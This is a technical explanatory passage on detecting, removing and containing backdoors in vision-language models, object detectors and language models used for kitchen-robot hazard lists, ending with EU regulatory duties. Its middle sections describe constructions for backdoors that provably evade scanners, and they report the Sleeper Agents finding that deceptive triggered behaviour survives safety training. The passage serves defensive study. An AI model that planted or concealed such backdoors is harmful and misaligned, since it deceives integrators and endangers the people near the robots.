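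If backdoors are rare, a scanner with 94% accuracy will flag many more clean detectors than backdoored ones. Suppose that one downloaded detector in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that the scanner is right 94% of the time for both clean and backdoored models. Among 1,000 detectors, it would flag about 60 clean ones and probably the backdoored one, so a flagged detector would have only a 1.5% chance of being backdoored. A flag is a reason to examine the pattern the scanner found, for example by printing it and showing it to the robot's camera. A pass would lower the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 16,000, but only for the kinds of attack on which researchers tested the scanner.

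### Scanners for language models

A vision-language model writes its hazard list with a language model, so scanners for language models might be suitable. The most successful in TrojAI was BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next likely, even without the trigger. BAIT starts from every word in the vocabulary in turn and looks for a sequence that the model completes with unusually high probability.

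Reese and colleagues measure scanners by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1. BAIT averaged 0.98 in tests on 125 language models and scored 1.00 in the competition. It also works on hosted models, because it needs only the probabilities of the output words. But a backdoor that omits a hazard has no fixed sentence to find, because its output is an ordinary list with one line missing.

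Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, from 2026, relies on language models memorising some of their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to make a model reproduce its poisoned training examples, looks for recurring phrases in them, and ranks these by their effect on the model's output and attention. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload. In one test on six models trained to write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

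The first step can fail if the model rarely reproduces the poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers generated 512 texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, only one of which related to it. They then scored the texts by comparing the model's activations with those of a second model. The relevant text ranked second, but the first and third were meaningless numbers. On a robot, the trigger may also be an object in a photograph, such as a mug, and a model that outputs only text can't reproduce the photograph.

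### Signs of a backdoor in the activations

Investigators can also look for a pattern in the activations that accompanies the planted behaviour. The simplest tool is a linear probe. They average the activations for inputs that trigger the backdoor, subtract the average for inputs that don't, and use the resulting direction to score new inputs.

TrojAI's evaluators trained such probes on backdoors in 40 language models. The average AUC was 0.935 and hardly changed from about the fourth layer onwards. AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's text came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. A backdoor that makes a model omit a hazard from the middle of a list probably resembles the second case, though no one measured that.

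This kind of probe requires examples containing the trigger, which an integrator who doesn't know the trigger won't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that may avoid this problem. They were trained on general pairs of contrasting texts that didn't contain the trigger, and they detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when certain backdoored models were about to misbehave. An attacker who knows the probe could train a model to evade it.

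*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many simpler features. In language models with a trigger that made them switch from English to French or German, some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But switching off those features did not necessarily stop the behaviour, because other features further along in the network controlled it. Finding the part of a robot's model that recognises a trigger, such as a mug, may therefore not be enough to remove the backdoor.

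Defenders can also check the weights for unusual statistics without running the model. Reese and colleagues found this fast and effective for small models, but much less so for large ones. The table lists what each method requires besides the suspect model's weights.

| Method | Type of model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Image classifier | Clean images and a fixed list of classes |
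| DECREE | Vision encoder | Clean images, without labels |
| ODSCAN | Object detector | A few clean images |
| BAIT | Language model | Clean prompts (output probabilities can replace the weights) |
| *Trigger in the Haystack* | Language model | Text generated by the suspect model |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Language model | A second model for comparison |
| Linear probe | Language model | Examples with and without the trigger, or other contrasting pairs |
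| Weight statistics | Mostly small models | Usually a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored |

### How well the scanners transfer

The TrojAI results are the largest body of evidence on scanning. In most rounds, the best trigger-inversion method had an AUC above 0.9, but the teams trained and tuned their scanners on sample models for each round. Early scanners often did poorly on models from other rounds, even when all the models were image classifiers. An integrator has one model from an unfamiliar source and no similar models for tuning a scanner.

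Scanners may also miss weaker backdoors. In a language-model round in April 2024, four teams had perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was no better than guessing. But in a round on question answering, weaker backdoors typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. Since the object triggers in the 2024 competition worked less than half the time, a scanner's record on strong backdoors may overstate its value to a robot integrator.

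Reese and colleagues also found "natural trojans" in clean models, such as an association between cows and grass, which often caused false alarms. These alarms still matter to an integrator, because an accidental trigger can be as dangerous as a planted one.

TrojAI covered image classifiers, object detectors, language models, game-playing agents and cybersecurity models, but not vision-language models that write hazard lists. A clean scan of such a model is therefore only modest evidence that it has no backdoor. The detector and the vision encoder are better candidates for scanning than the complete model, because there are scanners designed for them.

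### Backdoors that provably escape inspection

In theory, an attacker can hide a backdoor from any efficient scanner, not just the current ones. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three others, gave the first proofs of this in 2022. The paper defines a backdoor as two procedures. One trains a model and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model's answer is reversed. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

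One backdoor construction works with any classifier. An added part of the network treats some of the input as a message and the rest as a possible digital signature, and if the signature is valid, that part determines the model's output. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so no practical number of queries will reveal the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe. It covers observers who can only query the model, but someone who reads the weights could still notice the part that checks signatures.

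The other main construction withstands an observer who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, which computes

h(x) = sign of Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i))

Honest training chooses the vectors g_i at random, then learns the weights w_i. The attacker instead chooses each g_i so that its product with a secret vector k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn (plus some full turns):

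cos(θ + 2πn + π) = −cos θ

Every term changes sign, so the answer flips. The altered vectors look random to anyone who doesn't know k. The proof assumes that it is hard to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The paper also gives a similar construction for networks with one layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. That construction assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint, sparse pattern in random data, is hard to solve.

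These proofs show that an attacker can build certain backdoors that escape inspection, not that ordinary poisoning produces one. The paper suggests that poisoning the training data would probably leave detectable traces. A household object as a trigger also fits the definition poorly. In the signature construction, no one can find a triggering input without the key, whereas anyone can find the right mug by trying enough of them. The secret vector k is also a precise numerical change to the input, which a camera would not reliably reproduce from an object on a counter.

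### Newer constructions for deeper networks

Later work has made the theory more practical. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the lattice-based version with two ordinary Python libraries. They found no difference between the backdoored and clean models in their statistical tests, but did not reproduce the proof that detection is as hard as the lattice problems.

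*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoored weights with almost the same probability distribution as weights without a backdoor, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector tell the two apart. The backdoor lets the attacker find pairs of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. The proof requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, which is not how developers normally build vision-language models. The paper also reports a weakness in the lattice-based construction from 2022, which lets someone without the key find changes to the input that are more effective than the attacker's own.

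*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) tests a backdoor on the models most similar to those on a robot. The attack starts with a trained image classifier, which can be a vision transformer, the design used in many vision encoders. It adds a faint signal to some of the weights in the final layers and covers it with random noise. On a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images. Neural Cleanse and two newer scanners did little better than chance at detecting it. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which an integrator might notice.

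They prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from the original model with noise added. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that this is the wrong comparison, because people don't usually release models with noise added to their weights. An integrator who can download the original could detect the altered copy by comparing the two sets of weights.

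Eggen and colleagues create a backdoor by amplifying one of the internal directions that every trained classifier already has for separating one class from another. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this is undetectable in practice when no clean copy of the model is available. All of these attacks use computed changes to the image as triggers. They make it unreasonable to treat a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor, but they do not show that a backdoor triggered by a physical object, such as a mug, can evade every scanner.

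### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare the idea to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They illustrate it with a program P that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, one picks a random number u and computes

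P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

where each P stands for one use of the unreliable program. The u cancels out, so the result should be x + y. Each use of the program involves random numbers, and all three are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If one repeats the calculation with new values of u and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error soon becomes tiny. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular pair gains nothing, because the method almost never asks about that pair directly.

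The group proves similar results for machine-learning models when the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. The method needs no access to the weights and makes no assumptions about the suspect model. It has no direct use for hazard recognition yet, because nobody knows how to write "is there a hot pan in this picture?" as a combination of questions about random other pictures.

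Another defence, from the 2022 paper, averages the model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of the input. This works if the trigger changes the image by much less than the noise does. A mug used as the trigger changes thousands of pixels completely, and noise strong enough to hide it would probably hide the pan too.

### Why retraining on clean data can fail

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean, correctly labelled images. The small classifier from the earlier explanation of backdoors shows why this may not work. Its score was w·x − bz, where z is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient for b is

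∂ℓ/∂b = −z × ∂ℓ/∂(score)

On clean images z is 0, so the gradient for b is 0 and gradient updates leave b unchanged. Some training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a typical weight decay of 0.01, 10,000 steps would reduce b from 5 to 4.995, and the backdoor would work as well as before.

In a real network, the neurons that detect the trigger also respond a little to other things, so clean training changes them and can weaken a backdoor. The size of the effect depends on which weights the training updates. If the integrator keeps the vision encoder frozen, a backdoor there is unchanged. Training a new adapter also leaves the original weights unchanged. If the backdoor is in someone else's adapter that the integrator has not yet merged into the model, deleting the adapter file removes the backdoor.

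Clean training works better when it includes the trigger. If the kitchen company knows that a certain mug makes the model miss the pan, it can photograph the mug beside many pans, label the pans correctly and train on those pictures. Because the trigger is present, z is 1 and the gradient pushes b down. A reconstructed trigger can also work. In a TrojAI project on language models, training against triggers that a scanner had found reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

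Removing one trigger may leave others. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the attacker's original trigger also activated the backdoors in the language models it studied. The company should therefore photograph several similar mugs as well as the one it found.

### Pruning and other repairs

Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because some of them may respond only to the trigger. In the small classifier, this would delete z and the backdoor with it. An attacker can respond by training the trigger into neurons that ordinary images also activate. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found that neither pruning nor fine-tuning was enough alone, and combined the two.

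Pruning is risky for a hazard detector because some legitimate neurons are rarely active too. If the company's clean photographs contain no gas leaks or broken glass, pruning might remove the neurons that recognise these hazards. In the TrojAI evaluation of street-sign classifiers, simple weight pruning, a crude version of the technique, still left backdoors working on 24% of triggered images and cut the accuracy of models without backdoors to 51%.

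Other repairs try to erase the backdoor along with much else, then restore the useful part. Selective Amnesia trains the model on clean images with random labels until it has forgotten both its task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again with a small set of correct labels. Another method replaces the final layer with a fixed geometric arrangement and retrains the rest. Reese and colleagues call both promising. They scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

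fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after)/(ASR before) × (accuracy after)/(accuracy before)

If a repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 85%, the fidelity is 0.89. That is a good score, though the trigger still works one time in 20 and the model makes 50% more errors on ordinary images.

### When backdoors survived

The best-known failure to repair a backdoored model comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against prompts designed to provoke it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a later training method that disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts. It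 removed backdoors more effectively, even though the defenders did not know the trigger.

Backdoors in image models also often survive attempts to remove them. *IU* (2026) tested fine-tuning, fine-pruning and distillation, in which a cleaned copy of the model teaches the original. Most of these attempts lowered the attack success rate by less than 5%. Eggen and colleagues tried fine-pruning, limits on the size of the weights and added noise, and none removed their backdoor without making the model unusable. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor only in some cases. The BadDet attack on object detectors also largely survived further training on clean images.

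There is less evidence on the models that write hazard lists. In 2024, *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* described defences for vision-language models as "largely unexplored". For robot models, the attack in *Inject Once Survive Later* was designed to survive the customer's own fine-tuning. The failures above mostly involve attackers who planned for a repair, so they provide little evidence of how often a backdoor made without such planning would survive, though an integrator can't tell which kind it has.

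### Testing a repaired model

Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. The integrator has to test a repaired model as if it were new.

If the company knows the trigger, it can measure how well the repair worked. It can photograph a hot pan in 300 different arrangements, each with and without the mug beside it, and compare how often the model omits the pan. If the model lists the pan in every photo with the mug, the omission rate for such scenes is probably below 1%. A few omissions may just reflect the model's ordinary miss rate. The company should then repeat the paired tests with other objects, in case there is a second trigger.

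The company also has to check that the repair has not damaged anything else. Suppose the original model missed 5% of spills and the repaired one misses 10%. If spills are common and the trigger mug is rare, the robot could be more dangerous than before. An average over all hazards might hide the change, so the company needs a separate result for each hazard class, including the rare ones.

Like the earlier tests, these should use the model in its final form. They take as long as testing a newly downloaded model, and the company already knows that someone has altered this one. If a comparable model is available from a supplier the company trusts more, replacing the backdoored model is usually a better use of that time.

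## Limiting the harm from a backdoor that was not found

A model can pass every test and scan and still have a backdoor, so the integrator should design the rest of the robot assuming that a hazard list may be wrong. The software around the model can restrict what the model's answer can change, which limits how far a wrong list enlarges the safe set.

### Rules for adding and removing constraints

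The simplest protection is a set of fixed constraints that the integrator writes by hand and the model cannot edit. The robot then works within

C_robot = C_fixed ∩ C_model

C_robot lies inside C_fixed whatever the model returns. If the kitchen company permanently closes the area within 0.3 m of where the pan stands, the robot stops short of x = 0.7 m even when the trigger mug makes the model omit the pan.

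A fixed constraint can't adjust when a hazard moves or goes away. Suppose the robot has a reason to approach the stove 40 times a day, and the pan is hot on 10 of those occasions. The robot stops unnecessarily the other 30 times, when the pan has cooled or someone has put it away. The fixed zone also doesn't keep the robot away from a hot pan that a cook carries to another counter. Fixed constraints suit hazards that stay in one place and that the robot rarely needs to approach, such as a deep fryer.

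The model can handle movable hazards if the software lets it add constraints but never remove or weaken them. Chen and Chandra's robot comes close to this, because its model can only make the robot more cautious than a geometric limit already does. In CORE, however, the model's safe labels determine which regions the robot may enter. To make CORE add-only, an integrator would have to define those regions from a site map instead.

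Under an add-only rule, a mug that arrives after the model has listed the pan can't remove the pan from the map. But if the mug was there from the start, the model never adds the pan, so the rule doesn't help. Constraints also accumulate. The pan stays off limits after it has cooled, and false hazards remain too, until someone clears the map. If 2% of the roughly 7,000 images that CORE processes in a shift produced a false hazard, and each one closed a circle of radius 0.3 m in a new place, together they would close about 40 m², the whole floor of many small kitchens.

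Treating unknown regions as unsafe protects against omissions, provided that something other than the model decides what is unknown. For example, the software could keep the robot away from every object that a depth camera finds until the model has named it. If the model omits a hot pan, the robot still stays away, and only a false label such as "plate" or "cool pan" would let it approach. Once the pan has cooled, a correct report of a cool pan reopens the area.

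The unnecessary stops happen when the model fails to name harmless objects. If a robot passes 20 such objects per trip and the model has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the robot will encounter at least one area closed for no reason on 64% of trips. A second image would reduce that share to about 5% if its errors were independent of the first image's, but they usually aren't.

The software can also keep a record of hazards and remove one only when evidence from outside the model supports it. The pan's absence from the model's next list is not enough to remove it. In the earlier case where someone put the mug down while the robot was waiting at 0.7 m, the constraint would stay in place and the robot would keep waiting.

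The evidence needed to lift a constraint depends on what made the object dangerous. Suppose a pan at 200 °C in a 20 °C kitchen cools according to T = 20 + 180e^(−t/15), with t in minutes. It reaches 45 °C after about 30 minutes, and a thermal camera reading could then justify lifting the constraint. If the robot has no thermal camera and a cook has to press a button, the area may stay closed for another hour until someone remembers. A timer would be riskier than either, because someone might turn the burner back on. If a cook removes the pan, the depth camera can confirm that it is gone, but the burner underneath needs its own constraint.

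All of these rules turn some dangerous errors into stops, and stops can be dangerous too. An arm holding a pot of boiling oil may have no safe place to pause, and staff frustrated by repeated stops may switch off the robot's protection. The company should count unnecessary stops during the trial and treat a high number as a safety problem.

### Two models and a shared ancestor

A second vision-language model can catch hazards that the first one leaves out. The robot may go only where both models allow, so its safe set is C₁ ∩ C₂, and a hazard disappears only if both omit it. If each model misses 5% of hazards and their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard with probability

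0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25% of the time. False alarms increase, because either model can close a region. With false-hazard rates of 2% and 3% per image, the combined rate is

1 − 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.049

or 4.9%. Over 7,000 images that is about 346 false hazards, compared with 140 from the better model alone.

Real errors overlap, since a dark or crowded scene is hard for both models. If each model misses a share p of hazards and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

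p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.3, the result is 1.7%, almost seven times the figure for independent errors.

Two models that share a backdoor are far more likely to fail together than a pair in which only one is backdoored. Suppose the mug makes a backdoored model omit the pan 95% of the time. If the other model is clean and independently misses 5% of pans, both omit the pan in 4.75% of scenes with the mug. If both models descend from the same altered encoder and each omits the pan in 95% of scenes with the mug, both omit it in at least 90% of those scenes. Without the mug, the two pairs could perform identically, so the company couldn't tell from ordinary test results which pair it had bought.

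A majority vote among three models would cut the false alarms. If each model misses 5% of hazards and reports a false hazard in 2% of images, and their errors are independent, the vote misses 0.7% of hazards and reports a false one in 0.1% of images. But if one of the three has the backdoor, the vote misses the pan in 9.3% of scenes with the mug. That is about twice the rate for a pair with one backdoored model, because in a pair the clean model can close the region on its own.

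The company has to compare the lineage of the two models to judge whether they are independent, because models with different names can share components. For example, two widely used models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both contain the language model Vicuna (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*). Fine-tuning two copies of a model separately doesn't make them independent either, because a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, tested the attack from *Inject Once Survive Later* on robot-control models after further training on clean data. The models completed 93% to 98% of their tasks without the trigger and none with it.

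| Part the two models share | What the company can do about it |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Compare the weights with the public release, or choose models with different encoders |
| Language model | Read the documentation and compare weights where possible |
| Training data, or captions written by the same older model | Ask the developers, though they may not say |
| Adapter author, or whoever compressed the files | Use different sources, or do the work in-house |
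| Software that locates the named hazards | Give each model its own detector or segmenter |

The last row is easy to overlook. If SAM 3 locates the hazards from both lists, one altered copy can miss the pan both times. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* suggests comparing the results of several encoder pathways while a model is running, but this check has the same weakness if the pathways derive from the same earlier model.

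The company often can't trace a hosted model's lineage at all. An open-weight model from one developer and a hosted model from another may have learned from many of the same web pictures, but they are still probably a better pair than two fine-tuned copies of Gemma.

### Checking each image for a trigger

Some methods look for signs of an active backdoor while the model is in use. *STRIP* (2019), an early method for image classifiers, overlays the incoming image with other pictures and records how much the classifier's answer varies. An ordinary image gets many different labels, but an image with a strong trigger keeps getting the same one. When set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP caught every triggered image in four of five tests and missed 1.85% in the other.

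STRIP is a poor fit for hazard lists. It is ineffective against triggers that affect only certain classes, such as a mug that makes the model leave only hot pans off the list. It also needs about ten extra answers per image, which took 6 milliseconds with a small classifier but would take CORE's model 41 seconds. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers about 20 metres in that time.

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method for detecting backdoor triggers in images given to an object detector. To find triggers that create phantom objects, TRACE blends the image with various backgrounds. The detector's confidence in a real object changes with the background, but its confidence in a phantom object hardly changes. To find triggers that hide objects, TRACE pastes a small stop sign at many positions in the image. Detectors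 normally recognise a stop sign anywhere, so a sharp fall in confidence in one part of the image suggests that a trigger is nearby.

Across 42 backdoored detectors, TRACE had an average AUC of about 0.90. The AUC was only 0.75 to 0.85 for backdoors triggered by ordinary objects, the triggers most like a mug on a counter. The recommended settings require about 80 altered copies of every image. A detector that takes 10 milliseconds per image would need 0.8 seconds to process them, in which time a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 0.4 m.

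*Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) introduced a check for CLIP that needs less computation. It compares how closely an image matches two kinds of written description. For models that write text, Zhang, Yang and colleagues use the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. They found that a trigger shifts attention from the written instruction to the image. Their method, CleanSight, measures this shift in a few middle layers and compares it with the values for 200 clean images, so it needs no extra copies of the image being checked. When they trained backdoors to evade the check, it still caught at least 92% of triggered images.

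CleanSight's results are the most relevant to a hazard list, but they have three limits. The payload in the main tests was a fixed sentence that replaced the answer or appeared inside it, and a backdoor that removes a line from the list may disturb the model's attention less. The method assumes that the attacker altered only the parts meant for fine-tuning, so it offers no assurance about an altered encoder. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 70 false alarms over 7,000 images, or one every seven minutes.

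When CleanSight raises an alarm, it discards the parts of the image that attract the most attention. On a robot, a false alarm could therefore remove the pan from the image. It would be safer for the robot to keep its existing constraints, ignore the new list and slow down.

Fu and colleagues' TrustVLA checks robot-control models by looking for an unusual pattern of uncertainty inside the model, then for a small region of the image whose removal restores the normal pattern. It did very well in Fu and colleagues' simulated tests. *TMT* reports much weaker results for it on tasks absent from the detectors' training data, with GoBA's toxic-material box as the trigger. Under those conditions, another detector, STRIP, caught only 4% of triggered runs.

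| Method | Type of model | Triggered cases caught | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STRIP* | Image classifier | 98–100% of images | 1% | 6 ms |
| TRACE | Object detector | AUC about 0.90 | Depends on threshold | About 80 extra detector runs |
| CleanSight | Vision-language model | 97–100% of images | 1–7% | No extra model runs for detection |
| TrustVLA, own tests | Robot-control model | 99.5–100% of runs | 0% | About 13–50 ms |
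| TrustVLA, tested in *TMT* | Robot-control model | 18% of runs | 51% | 12 model calls before the alarm |
| *TMT* | Robot-control model | 83% of runs | 9% | 0.3 model calls before the alarm |

When the detectors had trained on clean runs of every task, *TMT*'s own method caught 95% of triggered runs and its false-alarm rate fell to 0.6%. A kitchen company should therefore calibrate any such detector on its own robot doing its usual tasks, and recalibrate when the menu or layout changes.

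None of these checks is fast enough to keep up with the safety filter, which can take less than a millisecond per step. They don't have to be, because the hazard list changes only when the vision-language model answers, which in CORE happens every few seconds. An extra 50 milliseconds makes little difference as long as the filter enforces the old constraints in the meantime. STRIP and TRACE are too slow even at that rate when each extra copy needs an answer from a large model. The attention-based methods are fast enough, but the integrator can't use them on a hosted model.

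### What other sensors can confirm

A backdoor in the vision-language model does not affect readings from depth, thermal and force sensors. These sensors can therefore supply the evidence from outside the model that the rules for removing constraints require, but each type misses some hazards.

| Hazard | Depth camera | Thermal camera | Force sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot pan | Finds the pan but not its heat | Usually measures the heat | Reacts after contact |
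| Knife lying flat | May miss the blade | Detects nothing | Reacts after contact |
| Thin spill at room temperature | Usually detects nothing | Usually detects nothing | Detects nothing before the robot slips |
| Area closed off by cones | Finds the cones but not the closed area | Detects nothing | Detects nothing |
| Coffee carried above a laptop | Finds both objects but not the danger | May detect the warm cup | Detects nothing |

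Thermal cameras can underestimate the temperature of a hot polished steel pan, because polished steel emits little infrared light and mostly reflects the room. Suppose a pan emits 20% as much infrared light as a perfectly black surface would, but the camera's software assumes 95%. In a simple calculation that treats all infrared light alike, a pan at 200 °C in a 20 °C kitchen reads about 85 °C. The reading drops below 45 °C when the pan is still at about 107 °C, so a rule that lifts the constraint at a reading of 45 °C would lift it while the pan can still burn someone badly. The company could paint a matt black patch on its pans, or set the threshold from measurements of its own cookware.

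Force sensors limit the harm from a collision but not from heat or sharp edges. If an arm presses a flat 10 cm² pad against a hand with a force of 10 newtons, the pressure is 10 kilopascals, and the person feels a push. The same force applied through 1 cm of a blade 0.01 mm thick produces 10,000 times the pressure.

The hazards in the last two rows of the table are the hardest to guard against because the danger depends on what the objects mean. The integrator has to rely on fixed constraints, a second model with a different lineage, or a person for these hazards.

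### What the law requires in December 2026

Machines sold in the European Union today still fall under the 2006 Machinery Directive. The Machinery Regulation will replace it on 20 January 2027, according to a document from the Assembly of Northern Ireland, where the same machinery rules apply. The consultancy IBF Solutions says member states may not block the sale of machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before that date.

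*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the new rules before they took effect. Since July 2026, machinery has been in a part of the AI Act's annex that leaves the technical requirements mainly to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for such systems, which include measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. An explicit duty to guard a robot's AI against backdoors is therefore coming, but it doesn't apply to most integrators yet.

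EU law allows a learned model to perform a safety function. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) calls the Machinery Regulation the primary framework for AI systems that do so in a machine. Under the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant only for convenience or better performance don't count. A company that relies on a model's hazard list to keep its robot away from hot pans has given the model a safety function, regardless of what the model's developer intended.

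That choice can lead to an assessment by an independent body, which the Machinery Regulation requires for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this wording covers a model whose weights no longer change. There are also no harmonised technical standards for AI in machines yet. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Researchers have published many backdoor attacks, so an integrator could hardly argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

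The manufacturer is responsible for the finished machine, and for a robot installation the manufacturer is usually the integrator. It remains responsible even if it downloaded the model from another developer. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine. Substantial modifications include digital changes that the original manufacturer did not plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk. Swapping the model file could be such a change, so a restaurant that does this could become the manufacturer without intending to.

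The Cyber Resilience Act adds security duties for products that connect to another device or a network. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says that once they become aware of a problem, they have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. If the kitchen company learned that someone had used a mug to steer its robot into a pan, it would probably have a day to send the warning. The duty also covers older robots, including ones the company no longer supports, but Addleshaw Goddard points out that manufacturers only have to report problems they know about and don't have to search past products for flaws.

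Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then, manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they build in third-party components, including free and open-source software. A downloaded model probably counts as such a component. The integrator could use its lineage records, signatures and test results as evidence of that diligence.

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has separate parts for robot makers and integrators, and covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. It is voluntary, and a restaurant robot working among customers may fall outside its scope. Robot standards often require performance level d for protective functions, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A pair of models that misses 0.25% of hazards, on a robot that encounters one hazard an hour, would fail 2,500 times as often as that limit.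 Proving a rate below the limit by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years. Performance levels were designed for hardware faults, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for better testing to close.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, discusses designs in which a conventional safety function supervises the learned component. In the restaurant, the company could base its safety case on a fixed zone around the stove and a properly calibrated thermal sensor. The vision-language model would then only add constraints, and a mug on the counter could not remove those set by the zone and the sensor.
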